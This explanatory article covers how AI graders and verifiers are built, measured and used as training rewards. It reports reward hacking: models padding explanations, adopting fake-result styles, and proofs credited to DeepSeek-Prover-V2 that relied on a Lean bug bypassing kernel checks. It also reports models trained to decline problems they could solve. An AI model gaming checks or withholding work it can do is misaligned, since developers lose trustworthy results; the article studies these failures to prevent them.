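### An objection to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, which is central to number theory, has real part 1/2, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, but a reader can check the statement being proved without reading them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib.

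According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the formal statement, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check with a second, independently written kernel found no errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

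J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was empty because it defines one of its geometric conditions as "True", so everything satisfies it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the files and traced the condition through the 1.48 million definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends. Nielsen was right that the proof uses the condition, but Schiller found no step that draws information from it, and the final theorem doesn't depend on any geometric assumption.

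The objection fails logically even without the trace. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is worthless if A can never be true, which was the fault in the benchmark problem with contradictory conditions. But if A is always true, the theorem proves B, even if A is trivial. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, whatever the condition's name suggests.

Nielsen's observation is relevant to whether the files explain why the hypothesis is true, which the kernel's verdict doesn't settle. As Schiller points out, nobody will learn why it is true from a condition that everything satisfies.

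### A procedure for checking and reporting

A grader that has to judge code can reduce both kinds of error in four steps. The delivery function shows how they work.

One way to check the new function is to run it and the shop's current program on past orders and examine every difference. A difference isn't always an error, as the PatchDiff sample shows. Agreement is also limited evidence, because the current program may have faults and past orders may not include every kind of order.

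The grader should write new tests that include values on either side of each limit, such as £49.99, £50 and £50.01. It should then write a few faulty versions of the function, such as one that ignores the destination, and add tests until each version fails. Before using the new tests to reject anything, it should run them on several correct solutions that work in different ways. A test that only one of them passes is probably too strict.

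**3. Specification review.** The grader should list everything the shop asked for and mark which tests cover each item. Faulty code may pass if a requirement has no test, and correct code may fail if a test checks for something the shop didn't request. If the rules don't settle the right answer for some orders, the grader should ask the shop instead of choosing an answer itself.

**4. Reporting what was checked.** Tests cannot establish that a submission is correct, so a grader should report that it "passes these tests," identify the tests, and describe what they leave out.

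For formal proofs, a person does the third step and software can do most of the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom use this arrangement in *FrontierMath Erdős* to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They took 50 of the formal statements from an existing public library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, checked that each one matched the original.

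A program called Comparator then accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a fresh check of the whole proof by the kernel. The fresh check matters because a bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug.

Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. When an AI system produces neither, the conjecture stays open, because a failed attempt doesn't show that the conjecture is false. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another, leaving 66 unresolved.

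For the delivery function, a report after the first three steps might read:

> The function passes the shop's three original tests but fails two of eight new ones. It charges £5 instead of £12 for a £20 order to Orkney, and it charges nothing instead of £5 for a £50 order to Leeds.

Once the model has corrected both faults, the grader could write:

> The function passes all eleven tests and agrees with the current program on 10,000 past orders. No test or past order covers an address outside the UK, and the delivery rules don't give a charge for one.

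## Training verifiers to recognise insufficient evidence

Training a verifier to recognise insufficient evidence takes examples made so that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. These are harder to make than tests for a code grader, where somebody can plant a fault in a working program and know it is there. The insufficient evidence could be an empty page, a page about something else, or a page that covers everything except the deciding fact. A verifier may learn to recognise only the kind in its training data and miss other kinds in use. FEVER, the dataset of Wikipedia claims, records no evidence for its undecided claims, so anyone who trains on it has to choose which kind to supply.

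### Five kinds of insufficient evidence

Qiu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using a procedure they call NEI-CAP (NEI stands for "not enough information"). They took scientific claims from SciFact and kept the supported and refuted examples comparable throughout. Only the evidence attached to the undecided claims changed:

- **Placeholder:** a fixed or empty "no evidence" marker.
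- **Predictable position:** sentences from the same part of each paper that don't decide the claim.
- **Unrelated:** a passage that belongs to a different claim.
- **Near miss:** a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it.
- **Cited but not decisive:** text from a paper cited for the claim, but not the part that decides it.

They trained a separate version of DeBERTa, a small language model, on each of the five kinds and tested every version on all five. The version trained on placeholders scored a perfect F1 on placeholders and zero on near misses and cited passages. Two other small models gave exactly the same result.

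Some near misses do settle the claim. Two people reviewed 250 near-miss and cited passages and found that 27 of them (10.8%) supported or refuted the claim. From the rest, the researchers kept 54 hard cases whose claims were not in the training data. The table shows how each version of the verifier labelled them.

| Insufficient evidence in training | Recognised as insufficient | Labelled "supported" | Labelled "refuted" |
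|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Predictable position | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| Unrelated | 21.6% | 57% | 21% |
| Near miss | 69.1% | 14% | 17% |
| Cited but not decisive | 67.9% | 7% | 25% |

With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 7% after placeholder training and anywhere from 59% to 79% after near-miss training. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

Qiu and colleagues describe the placeholder-trained verifier's mistakes as high-confidence errors, but their averages suggest otherwise. Across the 54 cases, it gave "supported" an average probability of 54%, "refuted" 45% and "not enough information" 1%. It almost ruled out insufficient evidence, but split the remaining probability nearly evenly between the other two verdicts. A 90% confidence threshold like the delivery shop's would have caught most of these errors, though it might also have blocked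 many correct verdicts.

Mixing several kinds of evidence helps if the mixture includes hard ones. Training on the three easy kinds together gave 17.8% on the hard cases, training on the two hard kinds gave 77.0%, and training on all five gave 91.5%. The mixture of all five may have scored highest because it had more examples. When the researchers trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mixtures of equal size, the two hard kinds gave 90.0% and all five gave 85.6%.

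Before training, Qwen recognised 96.3% of the hard cases. Training it on placeholders alone cut this to 1.1%, so a builder can destroy an ability the model already had. But Qwen initially scored so high partly because it overused the label "not enough information". On the main tests, it gave that answer 45% of the time, when the right share was 34.5%. After training on all five kinds, it used the label 34.3% of the time and was much better at identifying refuted claims, so it was probably a better verifier than before training, despite its lower score on the hard cases.

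Even cases that people have checked can contain a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues made 114 pairs in which the same claim appeared once with the deciding passage and once with other text from the same paper. The DeBERTa version trained on predictable positions had recognised none of the 54 hard cases, but it recognised all 114 insufficient passages in these pairs. Those passages were usually a single sentence, while the evidence in the hard cases averaged more than eleven sentences, so length may have given the answer away. Another small model with the same training also scored 100% on the insufficient passages, but it labelled fewer than 1% of the deciding passages correctly.

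### Training on pairs

Pairs like these can also train verifiers. The builder takes a case that the evidence settles and makes a second version without the deciding piece of evidence, so the verifier has to give different answers to two nearly identical inputs.

Deng, Cao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on FEVER in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026). In one example, a sentence in an article supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The second version of the article omits that sentence, so the right answer becomes "not enough information".

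Researchers tested each model by deleting the sentences it had cited and asking again. A model with ordinary training labelled 96.2% of claims correctly and kept 89% of that accuracy after the deletion. The model trained on pairs labelled 95.7% correctly and kept only 1% of that accuracy, which is what should happen when a verdict depends on the evidence.

Training on pairs lowered accuracy on other subjects. On a set of climate claims with all the evidence present, accuracy was 84.5% after ordinary training and 74.9% after training on pairs. Deleting evidence can also produce wrong labels, because FEVER's annotators recorded enough sentences to settle each claim, but not necessarily every sentence that could. If the article mentions elsewhere that Queen formed in London, "not enough information" is the wrong label for the shortened version. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by having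 three models look for further evidence and deleting whatever a majority chose.

Tests that delete evidence can reward a model for treating short evidence as insufficient. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) avoided this by replacing the deciding evidence instead of deleting it. They were training a model to decide when a doctor has asked a patient enough questions. They found dialogues in which one question and its answer raised a diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%, then swapped that exchange for another that left the rate below 30%. The right decision is to stop in the original dialogue and continue in the altered one. Both have the same number of questions, so the model can't learn to stop just because a dialogue is long.

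A pair tests only whether the verifier uses the item that changes. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, studied verifiers that must check both whether a statement about a patient agrees with that patient's X-ray report and whether the reference text it cites supports it. The usual tests remove or replace only the citation. A simple word-counting program that never saw the report passed those tests, and on one hospital's data it separated good statements from bad ones better than any of the untrained language models.

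Some of the verifiers were trained without examples of statements that the report contradicts. These also passed the usual tests, yet they accepted 83% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Adding such examples to the training data, in pairs with the same statement but different reports, cut this to 24%.

### Deciding when to close an investigation

The fact-checking verifiers received all their evidence at once, whereas an investigator has to collect evidence and then decide whether it is enough to name a cause. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, built a dataset called Nautil from 731 accidents, vehicle defects and server outages. Many of the official reports on these cases end with "cause undetermined".

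| Source | Cause established | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Four transport and chemical-safety boards | 110 | 30 |
| US aviation accident reports | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 7 | 123 |
| Servers at an internet company | 259 | 60 |

The model starts with a short brief, a few opening records and a list of titles for the other evidence, usually over a hundred items. It requests up to twelve items at a time. At the end, it either closes the case with a conclusion or leaves it open and states what is missing.

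In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two attempts. On the third, it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A test after the accident found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but still closed the case.

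Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 main test cases. However, GPT-6 Sol judged that 91% of Gemini's answers presented something as established that the evidence only suggested. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and put the figure at 55%. Gemini also wrongly named a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the officials had left undetermined, a count that doesn't depend on a judge.

The main test excludes the server cases because they have no official finding. Their labels are GPT-6 Sol's own decisions, and when it reinvestigated 39 of the cases it had closed, it closed only five of them again.

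### Three tests of the decision

The simplest measure Bi and colleagues use is balanced accuracy on the decision to close a case or leave it open. A rule that closes every case from the boards and leaves every other case open scores 83.0 without reading any evidence, while Gemini scored 79.3. The rule closes 18 of the 23 cases that should close (78%) and leaves open 36 of the 41 that should stay open (88%).

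The researchers therefore also calculated balanced accuracy within each source and averaged the results. The source rule scores exactly 50 on this measure because it gives every case from a source the same answer. The measure is imprecise, because only five of the aviation and vehicle cases in the test should close.

A second test checks whether a model's decision depends on the evidence. The researchers made two versions of each case that should close. In one, they removed the case's grounds, which are the items that the conclusion rests on. In the control, they removed the same number of other items. Both versions have the same source, question and amount of evidence. A model whose decision depends on the evidence should close the control and leave the other version open.

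One of these cases concerns faulty side air bags. The file contains 5,235 warranty claims, a record of the manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. After fine-tuning on Nautil, a model closed the case when two unrelated items were missing. When the repair record and the crash tests were missing instead, it treated the warranty claims as a sign of a possible fault and left the case open. Before fine-tuning, the same model closed the case based on the warranty claims alone.

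In the third test, a judge model checks whether the written answer gives the right cause and whether it overstates the evidence. If the case stays open, the judge model also checks whether the answer names evidence that is really missing.

### What fine-tuning changed

Bi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 545 worked investigations, most of them written by GPT-6 Sol with access to the official findings. The next table gives the results on the 64 main test cases, including results after the reinforcement learning that followed.

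| | Closes cases it should | Leaves undetermined cases open | Balanced accuracy | Within-source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 81% | 19% | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 45% | 93% | 69.2 | 60.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81% | 85% | 83.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Source rule | 78% | 88% | 83.0 | 50.0 |

The removal test used 23 cases:

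| | Closed without unrelated items | Closed without the grounds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 92.8% | −7.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 34.8% | −47.8 |

Fine-tuning made the model overstate less but hardly improved its ability to find causes. Overstatement fell from 97% to 35%, while the share of answers naming the right cause rose only from 54% to 56%. The share that named the right cause without overstating rose from 3% to 43%. On this measure, Gemini scored 9% with the same judge and 42% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

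The model became too cautious, closing fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. Also, only 32% of its open answers named specific missing evidence, compared with all of Gemini's.

When the researchers removed every training example of a case left open, the trained model never left a case open. Each example also included a running list of hypotheses, each marked as open, favoured or weakened. Leaving out that list did not reduce accuracy, but removing the grounds then lowered the closure rate by only 8.7 points, compared with 26.1 points when the list was included.

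### Rewarding the decision

Bi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A right decision to close or leave open scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, with small deductions for faults such as citing unread evidence. As the tables show, this raised balanced accuracy by 14 points but made the model's decisions depend less on the evidence. On the 20 cases where a check found no sign that the removed facts appeared elsewhere in the file, the effect of removing them shrank from 23.3 points to 5.0.

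The gain in accuracy is slightly uncertain because the researchers used 22 of the 64 test cases to choose which version of the model to keep. The loss of evidence dependence could be due to chance because the samples are so small. But a reward for the decision alone does not favour reading the evidence over recognising the kind of case.

Also rewarding the quality of the written answer made the results worse. When a judge model's quality score counted on every attempt, the trained model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. The researchers suggest that when every attempt at a case was wrong, the quality score still ranked the attempts, so training favoured some wrong decisions over others. Counting the score only when the decision was right avoided the collapse in correct closures, but balanced accuracy reached only 73.0.

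A simpler reward can also teach a model never to decide. The scoring rule that matches the shop's 90% threshold gives 1 for a right verdict, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding. A verifier that always decides and is right 60% of the time averages −3. If it learns to withhold every verdict, its average reward rises to 0, even though it has become useless.

A model would score better still by following the threshold, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why training may not teach it to do so. Changes that make a model withhold answers on hard questions can also make it withhold them on easy ones, and once it rarely answers, it gets little feedback that could reverse this. In their experiments, models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions they could still solve.

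Che and colleagues propose having the model always answer and state its confidence during training, and applying the confidence threshold only once the model is in use. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead keeps a reward for declining, but makes it smaller on questions the model can usually answer and reduces it further if the model starts refusing by default.

### A training recipe

Suppose the online shop wants to train a verifier to read test logs. One training question is whether the delivery function charges £12 for a £20 order to Orkney. The builder can make four logs that differ in a single line:

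| The line that changes | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| £20 to Orkney: returned £12 | Yes |
| £20 to Orkney: returned £5 | No |
| £20 to Shetland: returned £12 | Insufficient |
| £20 to Leeds: returned £5 | Insufficient |

The Shetland log is a near miss because it suggests that the function handles islands, but the function might recognise Shetland and not Orkney. All four logs are the same length, so the verifier has to read the line. The builder should make similar sets for many questions, and if the verifier uses several kinds of evidence, each kind should vary in some of the sets.

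Someone should then check a sample of the "insufficient" cases for evidence that settles the question. In the NEI-CAP review, about one in nine had such evidence.

The training data also needs many cases with a clear yes or no, balanced against open cases within each source. In Nautil's official reports, 276 cases stayed open and only 136 closed, which may be one reason the fine-tuned model withheld a verdict so often. The reinforcement learning drew equally from open and closed cases in each source, and the model then closed far more of the cases it should have closed.

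Before trusting a verifier's test score, the builder should check how well a simple program can score without reading the evidence. The program could use only the source of each case, the length of the log or the number of words the log shares with the question. If it scores about as well as the verifier, the test doesn't show that the verifier reads the evidence.

The builder should run the removal test, with its matched control, after every stage of training, because accuracy can rise while dependence on the evidence falls. Testing on a kind of case absent from the training data is also worthwhile. Nautil included 18 software faults of an unfamiliar kind, all of which the model should have closed. The model closed 94% before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

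## Using an imperfect verifier as the reward in training

When a verifier grades a finished program, a wrong pass affects only that program. When developers use the verdict as a reward in training, a wrong pass also makes the model more likely to write similar programs in future. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the usual training loop in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one task, for example eight.
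2. The verifier gives each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. The trainer adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The model learns only from these scores. If five of eight delivery functions pass and two of those five ignore the islands, the trainer reinforces all five equally. If all eight pass, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

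### How J scales the learning signal

We assume for now that the verifier's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct. J, also known as Youden's index, is then the true positive rate (the share of correct programs that pass) minus the false positive rate. For the shop's verifier, J is 95% minus 30%, or 0.65.

In a large group where 60% of the programs are correct, the average scores are:

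| | Perfect verifier | Shop's verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Incorrect programs | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Whole group | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Correct programs, relative to the group | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| Incorrect programs, relative to the group | −0.60 | −0.39 |

The shop's figures in the last two rows are exactly 0.65 times the perfect verifier's. To see why, let *c* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A program's average score is the false positive rate plus J × *c*. If a share *s* of the group is correct, the group average is the false positive rate plus J × *s*. Subtracting the group average from the program's average leaves J × (*c* − *s*). The false positive rate cancels because it raises every program's score equally.

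Training on a signal 0.65 times as strong should take about one and a half times as many steps. Many trainers also divide by the spread of scores within the group, which changes the factor from 0.65 to 0.69 in this example.

Rad and colleagues predict that over a long training run, if J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear and the model ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, accuracy drifts without direction, and if J is below zero, wrong answers replace correct ones. This assumes that the model sometimes gets the task right at the start, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

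One experiment tested the theory by adding random errors to the verifier's verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy.

| J | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
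| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The results change in the predicted direction, but the two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, so J alone doesn't determine the results even when errors are random. The runs were also too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. In theory, they wouldn't if training included a commonly used penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, because training would then settle at a level that depends on J.

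Other experiments fit less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4. A Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with 40% of the verdicts flipped, close to the 75.9% it scored with none flipped. Another Qwen model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, where J is zero. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have seen the test during training, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each.

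### Errors that a model can learn

Gupta and Joshi's main finding is that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow training down. Errors that depend on some feature of the answer can do much more harm, because the model can learn to produce that feature.

The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, who trained models on arithmetic and added different errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as usual. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, accuracy rose for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so J had fallen to almost zero. Measuring J before training would not have predicted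 this drop.

The worst case was a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. The models had picked up the style of answer in which the word usually appeared, rather than just inserting the word. In the second case, that style replaced the calculation with a made-up result. The damage depended on how often the model already wrote in that style and whether such answers tended to be right.

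A lower error rate didn't guarantee a better result either. The models did worse when the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The models probably learned to aim too high or too low.

The survey's conclusion is well supported in arithmetic but much less so in other domains. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several important results each come from a single run.

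### Why gaps in the evidence are dangerous

A gap in the designated evidence produces systematic errors, because the same thing goes unchecked every time. If no test covers the islands, a function that ignores them but is otherwise right always passes. For that fault alone, the false positive rate is 100%, so J is 95% minus 100%, or −0.05. The verifier passes the faulty function slightly more often than the correct one, even though its J across all programs is 0.65.

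How much a verifier's errors matter depends on whether training makes them more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's from a stricter set of about 105 per task. The copy trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but was only 0.20 points less accurate on new tasks. The true accuracy gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

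Almost none of the extra reward therefore reflected real improvement, but this was fairly harmless. About 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the strict tests. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and they didn't become more common during training. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so a larger model or a longer run might still learn to exploit gaps in the weak tests.

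In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), the model did learn to exploit a flawed verifier. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. A program could calculate exactly which facts determined each decision, so they knew the true score. One flawed verifier checked that an explanation included enough facts to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model began padding its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The medical rubrics described earlier had a similar weakness, because they mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

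Another flawed verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every explanation passed, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared verifiers by how often they preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of these mistakes, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too strictly. Generous scoring again did more damage when the team repeated the work with different software, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence on random errors is mixed, since the team cites a study of school maths problems in which wrong rejections did more harm.

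Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation for why models exploit some gaps and not others. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each question, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it was the same for every question, the share ended at 16% on average, and with larger training steps the share rose by 60 percentage points.

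The reason is that one set of parameters produces the answers to every question. When the verifier rejects a wrong answer on one question, training makes that answer less likely on the others too. This doesn't happen if the verifier accepts the wrong answer on every question. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why Zhang's gaps, which differed from task to task, did little harm. They haven't tested the idea on a full-sized language model.

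They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the verifier. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the scattered ones led to 90.9%. With larger training steps, the difference grew to 38 points. The verifier's score was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem. If the result holds for larger models, developers should start by fixing gaps that recur across many tasks, such as a grader's inability to open the database.

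### What the training record can't reveal

Developers can't find these errors from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a record that includes every answer, every verdict and all the model's internal values.

Imagine two shops that use the same tests. One delivers only to the mainland, and the other also delivers to the islands at a higher price. A function that ignores the destination is right for the first shop and wrong for the second. Training would produce the same programs, verdicts and model for both, so nobody could tell from the record which shop had a problem.

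So no method using the record alone can reliably detect that accepted errors exist or identify which accepted answers are wrong. Such a method also can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, because suppressing the function would help one shop and harm the other. It could still guess correctly by luck. An engineer who reads the programs may well notice the missing islands, but only by knowing something about deliveries that isn't in the verdicts.

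Audits, in which someone with further evidence checks whether an accepted answer is correct, can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each training step so that the errors found become less likely while the overall pass rate keeps rising as before. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so the pass rate can keep rising only if correct answers become more likely.

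The researchers tested this on a small model that rewrote strings of digits, using a verifier that checked only the end of each answer. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The task was simple and had one obvious loophole, so auditing a quarter might not be enough where there are many rare faults. The audits were also always right, whereas an auditor with only the verifier's evidence would add nothing.

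### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger checks | Computing time, or people's time to write tests | Faults that the new checks also miss |
| Audits of accepted answers | Further evidence on many answers | Kinds of fault that no audit covers |
| Correction for known error rates | A set of cases with known answers | Errors that follow a pattern |
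| No training on undecided cases | Less training data | The model's ability on those cases |

Stronger verifiers often help less than their accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was far more accurate than a standard maths checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Adding a model to a rule-based checker gained 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. Consulting a small model only when the rules rejected an answer gained slightly more and added 6% to training time, but this method can't catch wrong answers that the rules accept.

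It helps to know which tasks have gaps in their tests. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the problem.

A developer with a trusted but expensive verifier can reserve it for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it at every tenth step was enough to get training past most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

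**Audits** can require a lot of work. Egashira and colleagues' runs each produced 128,000 answers, 256 at each of 500 steps. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers in such a run could take up to 32,000 audits. That is feasible if a slow program can do them, but not if an engineer has to read each answer.

**Correcting for known error rates** takes less work. The trainer subtracts the false positive rate from each score and divides by J. With the shop's verifier, a pass becomes (1 − 0.30)/0.65, or 1.08, and a fail becomes −0.46. Correct programs then average 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. If the trainer also divides by the group's spread, it has to make the correction afterwards, or that division will cancel it. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J is small.

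*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a small set of labelled cases to estimate one pair of error rates for all tasks. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 6.7 points from such corrections with real verifiers. But the method assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. The function that ignores the islands passes every time, so it would average 1.08, still more than a correct function would.

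**Not training on undecided cases** means leaving them out rather than scoring them zero. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, five pass, one fails and the verifier reaches no verdict on the other two. If the undecided programs score zero, the trainer discourages them as much as the one that failed. If it leaves them out, it compares only the other six, and the undecided programs have no direct effect. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which sends some cases to a second check within a fixed budget. The system then uses separate cases to limit the risk of error in the verdicts it trains on.

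However, the model learns nothing from the cases left out. If they all involve islands, it won't get better at questions about islands. Leaving cases out can also reward a model for hiding evidence, as skipping rubric criteria can, so an answer should fail if it lacks evidence the model should have supplied.

A developer can also let the model itself decline to answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on school maths problems, using the scoring rule described earlier that penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know". The model was right 70.1% of the time, so declining scores better on average than answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.34. With a penalty 25% above that level, the model declined 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. With a penalty four times that level, it declined even problems it had always solved.

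## Measuring a grader and reporting unresolved cases

To correct for a grader's mistakes, a builder first has to know how often it makes them. Measuring this requires test cases whose correct verdicts someone has established using better evidence than the grader will have.

Suppose the online shop has a checklist of twelve orders, including a £20 order to Orkney, and a grader that reads each program's test log. The right verdict is "pass" if the log shows the correct charge for all twelve orders, "fail" if it shows a wrong charge for any of them, and "insufficient" otherwise.

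### Building the test set

An engineer collects logs like those the grader will see in use and runs each program on all twelve orders. The engineer then labels each case twice, once for whether the program is correct and once for the verdict its log supports. Both labels are necessary because a program may handle Orkney correctly even though Orkney never appears in its log. A grader that passes this program has guessed right but still overcommitted, meaning it gave a yes or no that the evidence doesn't justify.

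The set needs plenty of clear passes, clear fails and undecidable cases. These are invented results for 100 of each:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Grader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear passes | 84 | 4 | 12 |
| Clear fails | 6 | 85 | 9 |
| Undecidable | 31 | 9 | 60 |

The builder should report four results from this table:

- Errors on the clear cases it decided: 10 of 179 (5.6%), made up of 6 wrong passes and 4 wrong fails.
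- Share decided: 219 of 300 (73%).
- Overcommitment: 40 of the 100 undecidable cases (40%).
- Needless withholding: 21 of the 200 clear cases (10.5%).

A test set with only clear cases would miss the largest problem here. Suppose that in use, 50% of programs are clear passes, 30% are clear fails and 20% are undecidable. Out of 1,000 programs, the grader would pass 500, of which 18 would have a wrong charge in the log and 62 would have a log that doesn't settle the question. The estimate of overcommitment is rough because the test set has only 100 undecidable cases, so the true rate could be from about 31% to 50%.

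### A test on hospital records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of this kind, built from 750 cases in real hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The right verdict is "lack of data" if nobody took a blood test after the scan, and "medically ambiguous" if the patient was already on long-term dialysis, because the usual thresholds then don't apply.

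All sixteen AI systems tested were more prone to overcommit than to withhold needlessly. They gave a yes or no on 21% to 55% of the undecidable cases and withheld a verdict on 7% to 17% of the decidable ones. Systems with similar overall accuracy could overcommit at very different rates. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on 72.9% and 72.7% of cases, but they overcommitted on 38% and 21% of the undecidable ones. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), another medical test, also found that premature verdicts were more common than needless withholding, and that reducing one tended to increase the other.

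In one case, a patient with liver disease had abdominal fluid, which can become infected. The record contains no test of the fluid, so it can't show whether there was an infection. Thirteen systems still gave a firm verdict, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had noted that an important possibility was never investigated. The three systems that correctly withheld a verdict documented none of the required checks, so they may have been right by luck. A builder should read the reasons for a sample of withheld verdicts, not just count them.

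### What agreement with people shows

An engineer who sees only the line "passed all forty tests" would probably accept the program, as the shop's original verifier does. The two could agree on all 690 programs that pass, although 120 of those programs are wrong. Such agreement shows that the grader interprets the evidence as a person would, which is enough for a grounding check, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

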